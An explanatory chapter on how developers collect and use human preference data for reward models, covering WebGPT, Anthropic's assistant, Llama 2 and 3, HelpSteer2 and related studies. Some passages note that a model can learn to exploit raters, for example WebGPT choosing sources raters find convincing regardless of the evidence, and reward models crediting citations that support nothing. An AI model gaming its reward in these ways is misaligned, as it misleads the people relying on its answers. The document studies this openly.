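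WebGPT also beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed the references and hired new contractors, whom they gave only brief instructions, so the result doesn't depend on raters having learned the project's criteria. Nakano and colleagues still put more weight on the 56%, partly because many of the forum's questions get only a few low-effort answers.

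The project also gives a rough idea of how to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons, which the InstructGPT experiments didn't. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning and no such selection, they preferred the new answer 58% of the time. Doubling the number of demonstrations improved the imitation model's score by the equivalent of only a 53% win rate. If that trend continued, matching the gain from reinforcement learning would take between five and six times as many demonstrations, or about 7,000 more hours of work, which is about twice as long as raters spent on all the comparisons.

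The model seems to have learned less from the verdicts about judging sources. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. It told one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true. In its summary of the project, OpenAI doubted that the model had picked up much of the nuance in the raters' criteria, since it still made basic errors. The raters had scored some sources for trustworthiness, but those scores could affect training only through the verdict.

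### An auxiliary loss that made no clear difference

Nakano and colleagues did try to use some of the other annotations, through an auxiliary loss. This is a penalty for mistakes on a second task, which developers add to the penalty for the main one:

total loss = preference loss + λ × auxiliary loss

where λ sets how much the second task counts. The reward model gets an extra output that might, for example, predict whether a rater marked an answer's claims as supported. The score and the extra output both depend on the same internal representation of the text, so training on the second task can also improve the score. Developers can discard the extra output once training is over.

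This should help. The verdict on the garlic answers doesn't show whether the long one lost because of the season it gave, its length or its tone, so a reward model has to infer the reason from many other pairs. A label that marks the season as unsupported identifies the problem directly.

But the auxiliary loss did not significantly improve reward-model accuracy. The researchers reported this in a single sentence, without giving figures or saying which annotations they had tried.

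The experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. The project held about 5,500 comparisons out of reward-model training, so an accuracy of around 70% has a margin of error of about ±1.2 percentage points. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, so a gain of 1.2 points would match the effect of about 60% more comparisons. Testing both reward models on the same pairs would narrow the margin, but the experiment could still have missed a gain equivalent to hundreds of hours of rating.

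The annotations were also sparse. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step on only 10% of comparisons and could give just the final verdict on the rest. Perhaps 1,600 of the roughly 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model therefore required full annotations, though raters may have volunteered more. Towards the end, the researchers made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory.

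Even complete annotations would have partly repeated the verdict, because raters had already taken unsupported claims into account when they chose. Nakano and colleagues still called the idea a promising direction for research. But other researchers can't repeat the experiment on the public version of the data, which contains 19,578 comparisons with the strength of each preference but not the other annotations.

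### Later attempts at the same idea

DeepMind built a similar system, GopherCite, with a much simpler set of annotations. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had raters mark whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and then choose between the two answers. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 pairs to predict both the rater's choice and whether each answer had earned both marks, with equal weight on the two tasks. They didn't report results without the second task, so we can't tell whether it helped. They also told raters to prefer an answer with both marks to one that lacked either, so for those pairs the choice already reflected the marks.

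Menick and colleagues also used the marks to choose training examples. They took about 5,000 of the model's own answers that had received both marks and trained the model to imitate them, which saved them from paying people to write demonstrations. Comparisons alone are less suitable for this, since the better answer in a pair may still be bad.

More recent evidence favours the auxiliary loss. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on preference comparisons and also to predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the average score of a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 64.2% to 71.0% with a small training set and from 68.2% to 72.8% with a large one. However, the ratings came from additional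 datasets, so the model also saw more answers. The best competing method, which used no such ratings, reached 69.5% and 71.5%.

Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test of how reliable reward models remain when a language model is tuned against them. They kept only scored answers that also appeared in the preference data, so the scores were the only new information. As they optimized harder against the jointly trained reward model, the answers kept improving. Two competing methods eventually made answers worse, one under reinforcement learning and the other when picking the best of many answers. A larger reward model judged the answers instead of people, which weakens the result. Still, it suggests that an auxiliary loss can have benefits that aren't captured by reward-model accuracy, the only measure the WebGPT researchers reported.

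### Annotation that helps the rater

Annotations can give the reward model more to learn from, and they can also make the rater look more closely before giving a verdict. Someone who has to mark every claim in the garlic answer will probably open the reference and notice the wrong season, which improves the verdict even if the developer throws the marks away. The auxiliary-loss experiment tested only whether the annotations helped the reward model, so it gives no reason to drop the steps that produced them.

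Nakano and colleagues believed that raters agreed more often when they had a clear procedure for checking claims against sources, but they published no agreement figures for raters without one. They also didn't report whether agreement differed between the 10% of comparisons where every step was required and the rest.

Better evidence comes from research on search engines. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues collected more than 10,000 judgements of how relevant web pages were to a search topic. Some workers also had to copy out a passage that justified their judgement. Their judgements were more reliable, even when the researchers ignored the passages. Experienced workers took 29 seconds per judgement with this extra step and 27 without it. WebGPT's steps required much more work, so the same benefit might take more time there.

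*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on a public website from people who asked a question, saw answers from two web-searching models and picked one. Voters didn't have to check the citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones, and the two effects were nearly equal (0.29 and 0.27 on the same scale). Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But a reward model trained on such votes could learn to reward citations whether or not they support anything, a mistake that WebGPT's fourth step should catch.

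Checking claims against references has a limit, because the model chooses the references. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for picking sources that raters will find convincing, even if the rest of the evidence points the other way. Raters can also mark a false claim as supported. When GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, it quoted a page about the company's slogan, and the raters marked the answer as plausible and supported.

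## Anthropic's assistant and Llama, 2022 to 2024: how strongly raters prefer an answer

WebGPT let raters say that one answer was "much better" than the other, but trained its reward model as if they had only said "better". Preference strength is probably the easiest extra information for a rater to give, since someone who has just read two answers about planting garlic needs only a moment to add that the first is significantly better. Anthropic and Meta both collected this label on a large scale between 2022 and 2024. Anthropic used it only to throw out the weakest preferences. Meta built it into the reward model's loss, measured a small gain and removed it a year later.

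### A scale used as a filter

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chat assistant, mostly with language models of 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model about whatever they liked and chose between two replies at every turn. They asked for help and picked the more helpful reply for one dataset, and tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one for the other. Together the datasets contained about 162,000 comparisons.

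The crowdworkers marked each choice on the eight-step scale described earlier. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. This may have discarded useful data, since Stiennon and colleagues had found that even their raters' less confident judgements improved the reward model. But Anthropic's labels were noisier. Its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the weakest preferences may have contained little but noise. The researchers had picked their regular crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations, guessing that people who write well also judge well. These workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, even though they had been told that lying isn't helpful.

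The reward model still learned something about the strength of preferences. Bai and colleagues checked whether the gap between two scores predicted how often crowdworkers would choose the higher-scoring reply. For reward models trained only on the helpfulness data, the predictions were very accurate. When the Bradley-Terry formula gave a reply a 73% chance of being chosen, crowdworkers chose it about 73% of the time. So a reward model can infer the size of a difference from many one-bit votes, as Thurstone's theory implies, and a strength label is useful only if it adds information that the votes don't already provide.

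### Llama 2's margin

Meta tested this directly while building Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, reported collecting 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic's, in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Each rater wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure".

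Meta's researchers showed raters only two answers at a time, mainly to collect more diverse prompts. A rater who reads two answers, instead of InstructGPT's four to nine, can write another prompt sooner. The researchers didn't test this choice against other schemes, which they said were worth considering.

Many of the Llama 2 researchers had at first preferred demonstrations, which contain more information per example. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and moved more of the raters' effort to comparisons, because a check of 180 examples had shown that the model trained on the demonstrations often wrote answers as good as the raters' own.

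To use preference strength, they subtracted a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(m − gap))]

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. In the garlic example, the right answer led by 1 and the loss was 0.31. With a margin of 1, the loss rises to 0.69, as if the reward model had scored the two answers equally. The gap has to reach 2 before the loss falls back to 0.31. The force widening the gap also grows, from 0.27 to 0.5. The reward model therefore learns to put more distance between two answers when a rater has said that one is much better.

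Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins. From "significantly better" to near-ties, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the helpfulness reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Rater's label | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
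| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin improved accuracy most on clear-cut pairs, though the large margin slightly reduced it on near-ties. Overall accuracy rose by about half a percentage point. The researchers had held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so the test set had at most 14,000, and each average is uncertain by at least 0.8 points in either direction. The differences between the three reward models are more reliable than the averages because all three judged the same pairs, but the effect is still small.

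A small gain can be worthwhile when the label takes almost no effort to collect. In the summarization project, each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points. At that rate, matching a half-point gain would take over a third more comparisons, though Meta's data may have followed a different curve.

The margin also had the side effect of pushing scores towards two extremes, more so when it was large. Touvron and colleagues warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such a change. The margin also weakens the link between score gaps and win rates that Anthropic's researchers had checked, because the loss now trains the model towards a wider gap than the votes justify.

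### What the accuracy test could miss

Even the model trained without a margin was much more accurate on pairs where raters called one answer significantly better than on near-ties. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since raters also agree with each other more on clear pairs. But it also means that the reward model had already learned, from the votes alone, most of what it needed to order the clear pairs correctly.

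Accuracy measures only whether pairs are in the right order. A margin could leave every order unchanged and still improve the trade-offs between prompts that concerned Whitfill and Slocum, because those trade-offs depend on how much each difference matters. Their price labels also hardly changed accuracy but did raise a benchmark score. Meta's ablation compared only reward models, so it can't rule out a similar benefit from the margin.

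Meta's scale wasn't well suited to measuring importance, however, because it mixed importance with certainty. Its lowest level combined "negligibly better" with "unsure", so a rater who saw no real difference and a rater who couldn't follow either answer would tick the same box. The higher levels had a similar problem. A rater may be certain that a missing comma makes an answer worse without thinking it much worse, and another may suspect a serious error without being certain. Split votes already give some information about certainty, but only a rater can say how important a difference is.

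### Llama 3 without the margin

Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. This would be expected if the label mostly duplicated the votes. With little data, a reward model has too few similar pairs to learn how much a particular fault matters, so a margin helps. As comparisons accumulate, the votes provide the same information.

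Llama 3's raters still recorded preference strength, on nearly the same four levels, but the researchers used it only to decide which comparisons to keep. For both the reward model and DPO, they trained on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest, a much stricter filter than Anthropic's. Raters could also improve the chosen answer, which gave some prompts a third, higher-ranked answer.

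### Safe or unsafe

When Meta's raters compared answers for safety, they also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, which proved far more useful. Meta left out any pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Of the remaining pairs, 47% had two safe answers, 35% had two unsafe answers, and 18% had a safe answer that the rater preferred to an unsafe one.

The Llama researchers trained the safety reward model with an auxiliary loss that taught it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. This raised average accuracy on comparisons only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but it raised the share of unsafe answers that the model caught by scoring them below zero from 73.0% to 90.4%.

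Comparisons can't supply a threshold like this, however many a developer collects. Suppose two answers explain how to build a bomb, and the reward model scores the vaguer one 1.2 and the more detailed one 0.2. Two harmless answers about garlic get −3 and −4. Both gaps are 1, so if raters preferred the higher-scoring answer each time, the loss is 0.31 for each pair. Raters never compare answers to different prompts, so nothing in training corrects the bomb answers' higher scores. Adding a constant to every score afterwards doesn't fix this, because each prompt could need a different correction. In 82% of Meta's safety pairs, the answers were either both safe or both unsafe, and the rater's choice didn't show which.

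In practice, the scores were less arbitrary than this allows. A reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so features that raters prefer in one conversation, such as a polite refusal, tend to raise scores in others. This is presumably how the model caught 73% of unsafe answers without the label. Touvron and colleagues also had people rate answers from 1 to 7 and found that the reward models' scores rose with the ratings, even though the models had been trained on pairs.

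The improvement from 73% to 90% may overstate the label's value. A model that lowered all its scores would also catch more unsafe answers, but it would raise more false alarms, and the ablation results don't include false alarms. But accuracy also improved slightly, so the reward model probably did learn more about safety. Unlike many of WebGPT's annotations, the safety label recorded a fact that the choice between two answers left out.

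### Close pairs multiply

Preference strength can also show developers when their comparisons are becoming less informative. As Llama 2 improved, the share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better/unsure" rose dramatically from batch to batch, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Bai and colleagues had a related problem, in that their reward models became less accurate when both replies had high scores. They gave three reasons: telling two sophisticated replies apart may take more skill, the training data contained few excellent replies, and two good replies will usually have similar scores.

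Developers can make the differences between answers larger. Meta drew the two answers from different versions of its model and asked raters for harder prompts as the model improved. A filter like Llama 3's doesn't stop the trend, and it becomes more expensive as it discards more of the comparisons raters have made.

Near-ties may also be more useful than they seem. Suppose a hundred pairs of garlic answers differ only in whether they open with a cheerful greeting, and raters split evenly. Each vote is close to random, but together the votes train the reward model to give the greeting no weight. If the developer discards these pairs, greetings remain only in pairs where raters had some other reason for their choice. The model may then learn to reward the greeting in an answer that raters preferred for giving the correct season.

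DPO makes near-ties harder to use. Its loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The risk is greater when the answers are nearly the same, because most changes that make the rejected answer less likely also affect the chosen one. Llama 3's researchers partly guarded against this by adding a small imitation term to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely.

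Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, took that idea further. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by AI models, and defined each pair's margin as the difference between its two scores. They first used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on each of three sets of 5,000 pairs, with large, medium and small margins. Smaller margins produced worse models. Several research groups had responded to similar findings in 2025 by discarding the close pairs. Pang and colleagues instead trained a model by DPO on the clear pairs, starting with the largest margins, and then trained it to imitate the better answer in each of the 7,387 closest pairs.

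On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges answers against GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate after correcting for length rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. Imitating the close pairs also did better on this measure than dropping them. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method was also very sensitive to the cutoff for close pairs. When the researchers treated about half the pairs as close instead of about a tenth, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped to 3.8%.

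These results suggest that the value of a close pair depends on the training method, which could explain why Stiennon and colleagues' reward model benefited from uncertain judgements that might have harmed a model trained with DPO. The results are weaker evidence about human labels, because a small difference between two AI scores isn't the same as a person reporting that two answers are hard to separate.

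### Buying comparisons by the batch

Older comparisons also become less useful. Meta's researchers found that a reward model can quickly become less accurate on answers from a newer model, so they collected fresh comparisons before each round of tuning. For Llama 3, they ran six rounds, training the reward model on all the comparisons they had kept so far but using mainly the latest batches for DPO.

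Anthropic's project provides some of the better evidence that fresh data helps. For about five weeks, its researchers retrained the assistant roughly weekly and had crowdworkers compare replies from the new versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. The crowdworkers had probably also improved at the task, and the new data enlarged the training set, so the researchers ran another experiment with the amount of data held fixed, which supported the same conclusion.

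On the Latent Space podcast, around the start of 2024, Nathan Lambert estimated that Llama 2's comparisons cost 6 to 8 million dollars, or about $4 to $6 each. This is an outsider's guess, since Meta didn't publish the cost. An earlier estimate of 20 to 30 million dollars was too high because it treated every turn of a conversation as a separate prompt. Lambert added that the price rises roughly in line with the minutes a task takes, and that every extra button adds to it. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer therefore adds little to the price, because they have already read the answers.

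According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, a small contract for comparisons costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the supplier spend the first weeks correcting the instructions, and the buyer expects to throw out more of those early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If the buyer's training system isn't ready, the deliveries continue anyway, with raters judging answers from a model that the team no longer trusts. The buyer often can't postpone because suppliers schedule their workers weeks or months ahead.

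Unfamiliar kinds of feedback are at a disadvantage that has little to do with how much information they contain. Lambert warns that data which doesn't fit into an existing training pipeline often goes stale and is wasted. Every team that does RLHF already has a way to train on comparisons. If a team orders a more elaborate label, the answers its raters judged may come from a model several versions old by the time the team works out how to use the label.

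Outsiders can check very little of this. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the published documentation for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Developers' datasets had grown from 50,000–200,000 pairs in the early projects to millions, but the only preference data released for any of the six families was Anthropic's from 2022. Most of the detailed accounts also dated from 2022 and 2023. The most recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't explain how the companies used human judgements in training, or whether they still did.

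Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides secrecy: developers may have had nothing new to report about their methods, they had turned their attention to reasoning and other abilities, and they were replacing human judgements with AI-generated data. Nobody outside Meta can repeat the margin experiment on Llama 2's comparisons or find out how quickly the benefit shrank for Llama 3. Lambert wrote in 2026 that no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The chipmaker Nvidia released the largest recent public collections, under the name HelpSteer.

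## HelpSteer2, 2024: ratings, comparisons and written reasons for the same answers

By 2024 there were public datasets of both ratings and comparisons, but researchers couldn't use them to tell which kind of label was better because the datasets differed in almost everything else. Anthropic's 2022 comparisons covered replies from its early assistants. The crowdsourced Open Assistant project had ratings of different answers to different prompts, and the ratings in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4 instead of people. If a reward model trained on one dataset beat one trained on another, the cause could be the prompts, the answers, the raters' care or the type of label.

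In June 2024, Nvidia researchers released ratings of about 21,000 answers in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). A reward model they trained on the ratings took first place on RewardBench with 92.0%. They attributed this partly to the format, arguing that a rating gives a reward model more information than a choice between two answers does. Less than four months later, they released comparisons that raters had made of the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Reward models trained on matched data in the two formats performed about equally well.

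### Five ratings, a choice and a reason

Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers left out prompts containing code because their raters weren't qualified to judge them. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the answers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Each rater saw a prompt with two answers and scored both on five axes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each axis had five levels, which the dataset stores as 0 to 4.

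The rater then chose the better answer and marked it slightly better, better or much better. Ties weren't allowed, though a rater could reject both answers as invalid. Finally, the rater wrote a reason for the choice, about 100 words long on average. For the garlic question, a rater might give the short answer 4 for helpfulness and the long one 1, mark the short one "much better", and explain that the long one gives the wrong season.

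At least three people labelled nearly every pair. The researchers kept the three labels closest to one another, averaged them, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. This raised rater agreement on the comparisons from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is an automatic result of discarding the labels that disagreed most.

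The raw figure better reflects how consistent the raters were. It is close to the 0.47 for helpfulness ratings early in the project, before the researchers clarified the instructions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show the large advantage in consistency that OpenAI's researchers had seen with comparisons. One possible reason is that Nvidia's raters scored the two answers one after the other, so they could judge each against the other.

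Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also chose to collect real comparisons instead of inferring them from the ratings. Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is better. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

### Two kinds of reward model

A regression reward model learns to predict the rating itself. Its loss is the squared error:

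loss = (predicted rating − rater's rating)²

If raters gave the short garlic answer a 4 and the model predicts 3, the loss is 1, regardless of the other answer. Training on ratings therefore gives the scores a fixed zero point, which comparisons lack. A prediction of 4 is supposed to mean "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard every training example that scores below some threshold. The scores from Nvidia's best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench and had no such fixed meaning.

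For the comparisons, the researchers tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. One was the plain version, and another subtracted a margin, as Llama 2's had. The third was new and multiplied the loss by the preference strength, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

The scaled loss is like showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. It concentrates on serious mistakes, whereas a margin also keeps separating answers that are already in the right order. If the reward model already scores the "much better" answer 4 points higher, the gradient widening the gap is 0.27 with a margin of 3 and only 0.05 with the scaled loss. If it instead scores that answer 3 points lower, the gradient is 2.86 with the scaled loss and 1.00 with the margin, barely above the plain loss's 0.95.

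The scaled loss also gives less relative weight to slight preferences, where raters are most likely to be wrong. But if a rater rates the wrong answer "much better", that mistake counts three times.

### The head-to-head scores

All the reward models in the table started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The overall score is the average of RewardBench's four categories. The Chat-Hard category mostly pairs a great answer with a merely good one, so it is the closest of the four to what Nvidia's raters were judging.

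| Training data and method | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Ratings, all five axes | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| Written reason followed by a verdict | 88.1% | 82.2% |
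| Verdict only | 90.0% | 80.0% |

The best model trained on ratings alone beat the best model trained on comparisons alone by 0.3 percentage points. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so each overall score is uncertain by roughly a point either way, and a 0.3-point difference is too small to show that either format is better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the label. For comparisons, that includes preference strength. Using it added 1.2 points with the scaled loss and nothing with the margin loss.

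The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. This probably inflates all the results a little, which is another reason not to give small gaps much weight.

The two formats weren't tested on the same number of pairs. The ratings covered 10,681 pairs, but only 7,118 had usable comparisons, because the researchers dropped pairs where raters' choices cancelled out. The comparisons did about as well with a third fewer pairs, which might suggest that they are more informative. The experiment can't show which format makes better use of raters' time, though, because a developer also pays for the discarded pairs and neither paper reports how long raters spent on each kind of label.

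### Combining the two

The researchers got their best results by training on helpfulness ratings first and then on comparisons. To check whether the comparisons helped, they repeated the second stage with pairs derived from the ratings. That model scored 92.9%, no better than the ratings-only model it started from, while the one trained on real comparisons scored 93.7%. This suggests that raters' choices contained information that their ratings didn't. The evidence isn't strong, because the gain over the ratings-only model was only 0.7 points and appeared only with the scaled loss.

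The order of training also mattered. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave 92.2%, possibly because the first stage produced scores far outside the 0 to 4 range, so the second stage started with very large errors.

In a last step, the researchers moved the model's weights further in the direction the second stage had changed them, after trying a range of distances. This raised the score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

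That record is now mostly of historical interest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (February 2026) reported 93.6% for a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Researchers still use RewardBench, but often alongside harder tests. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) pairs it with RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors without favoring a polished style.

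*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench. The reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The best model listed in the paper scored 84.1%. A year later, in a comparison by *Skill-RM* (2026), that was still the highest score among ordinary reward models, which output only a number.

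Malik and colleagues also found that small differences on such benchmarks may not matter much for training. They used PPO to tune a language model against each of 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on the new benchmark produced about equally good language models, if they were built from the same model family as the one being tuned and had trained on similar prompts.

Nvidia's own tuning experiments support the same conclusion. With the reward model that scored 94.1%, PPO produced a language model that scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard, while REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, produced one that scored 85.0. The choice of algorithm made a far larger difference than any choice of label in the table. The researchers didn't tune language models against the matched reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons, so they tested the two formats only on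 how well those reward models judged finished answers.

### What the other four axes added

The reward model trained on all five axes did slightly worse than the one trained on helpfulness alone, even though it had an advantage. The researchers combined its five outputs into one score, using a search to find the weights that did best on RewardBench. Each weight could take 21 values, which gives about four million combinations, including one that counts only helpfulness.

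The ratings suggest why the extra axes didn't help. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so it mostly repeated the same judgement. Coherence averaged 3.6 out of 4, so it did little to distinguish one answer from another. Complexity and verbosity varied, but their correlations with helpfulness were only 0.18 and 0.06. Wang, Dong and colleagues had expected the verbosity ratings to stop a reward model from mistaking length for quality, but any such effect made no visible difference to the overall score.

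Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggested that extra axes can still have benefits that accuracy doesn't capture. The axes are also useful to a developer who doesn't want one overall score. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used HelpSteer2's five axes to define different sets of preferences and tested how well a model could be steered towards each. One person could then use the ratings to target short, simple answers, and another could use the same ratings to target long, technical ones.

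### What the written reasons added

To use the reasons, which ran to about 100 words per pair, the researchers trained a model to read both answers, write a comparison as a rater would, and finish with a verdict. It scored 88.1% overall. When they trained the model to give only the verdict, the score rose to 90.0%. Both versions did worse than the reward models that score one answer at a time.

The loss varied by category. The model trained with reasons did better on Chat-Hard, scoring 82.2% against 80.0%, but worse on mathematics and code, scoring 84.9% against 90.9%. Nvidia's raters had seen few mathematics and code prompts, so imitating their explanations may have taught the model habits that didn't transfer. Using several reasons for the same pair did help, as the overall score fell to 86.1% when the model was trained on one reason per pair instead of up to three.

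This experiment tested one fairly crude way to use written reasons. The training set had fewer than 7,000 pairs, and the raters received almost no guidance on what to write. The training also rewarded the model for reproducing a rater's wording, whether or not that wording led to the right verdict. Researchers have since tried other methods.

The reasons did give the researchers a view of what the raters thought they were judging. When the researchers used a language model to classify the reasons, 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, and only 5.9% stylistic qualities such as friendliness. But the guidelines had told raters to put following instructions and correctness first, so someone who chose the garlic answer for its warmer tone would have had good reason to write about something else.

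### Data quality against format

In Nvidia's experiments, scores differed much more between datasets than between formats. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model on each of four datasets and tested it on Chat-Hard, where guessing gives 50%. The model scored 54.6% with Anthropic's comparisons, 59.2% with Open Assistant, 59.7% with HelpSteer (Nvidia's earlier dataset) and 80.3% with HelpSteer2.

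The comparison with the earlier HelpSteer is the most informative, because both datasets have ratings on the same five axes. Better data in the same format added about 20 points. A later experiment compared the two formats on the same answers, and the best ratings-only and comparisons-only models differed by less than one point on Chat-Hard. The difference was about four points if the comparison model ignored preference strength.

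But "quality" includes several differences between the datasets. The first HelpSteer had one rater per answer, and HelpSteer2 had at least three. The newer answers also came from stronger and more varied models and were three times as long on average. Most of the newer prompts came from ChatGPT users, whereas the older ones were business tasks such as summarizing documents. Chat-Hard also resembles HelpSteer2 more closely than the older datasets do, so part of the 20-point difference may come from a better match with the test. On RewardBench as a whole, HelpSteer2 led Open Assistant by a smaller margin, 88.8% to 79.1%.

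In a narrower test, the researchers changed only how they cleaned the labels. When they put back the pairs on which raters had disagreed widely, the score of their 93.7% model fell to 92.7%. When they also averaged all the raters' labels instead of the three closest to each other, it fell to 92.3%. The total drop of 1.4 points is about as large as the gap between the best and worst models trained on ratings alone or comparisons alone.

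### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

In Nvidia's data, the ratings and comparisons mostly agreed. The strength of raters' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings. By contrast, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had reported a year earlier that ratings and comparisons of the same answers disagreed about 60% of the time.

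Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers pooled three people's labels for each item, turned the ratings into comparisons and checked 500 pairs. The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In the remaining 14%, the formats produced opposite winners.

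One pair shows how ratings and comparisons can disagree. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling that followed a long list of rules, and neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle while the first was "kind of boring". The people who scored the answers separately checked them against the rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2.

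Some of the disagreement must be noise. If a tie against a winner counts as half an agreement, the two formats agreed 63% of the time. By the same measure, a single person making comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with no change of format. Pooling three people on each side should have raised the 63%, so format probably does have some effect, but much less than one would infer from the headline 60%.

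Seeing both answers may also matter more than whether the label is a score or a choice. Bansal and colleagues collected a third set of labels by having both answers in a pair scored together, and those scores disagreed with the scores for single answers 58% of the time. Nvidia's raters always saw both answers, and the same person gave the ratings and the choice, which helps explain why their ratings and choices matched so well. Raters may also have wanted their choices to be consistent with the scores they had just entered.

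Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affects which model wins. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and people judged these against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.0 with the ratings-trained one.

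The reversal is weak in the human judgements, because a gap of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be chance. It was clearer when GPT-3.5 judged the answers, with smaller reward models. The model trained on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated answers, and lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when GPT-3.5 compared them. The pattern held when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and used the same loss for both, so the labels themselves were responsible. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied those labels, and a reward model trained on its ratings will naturally do well when GPT-3.5 rates the results.

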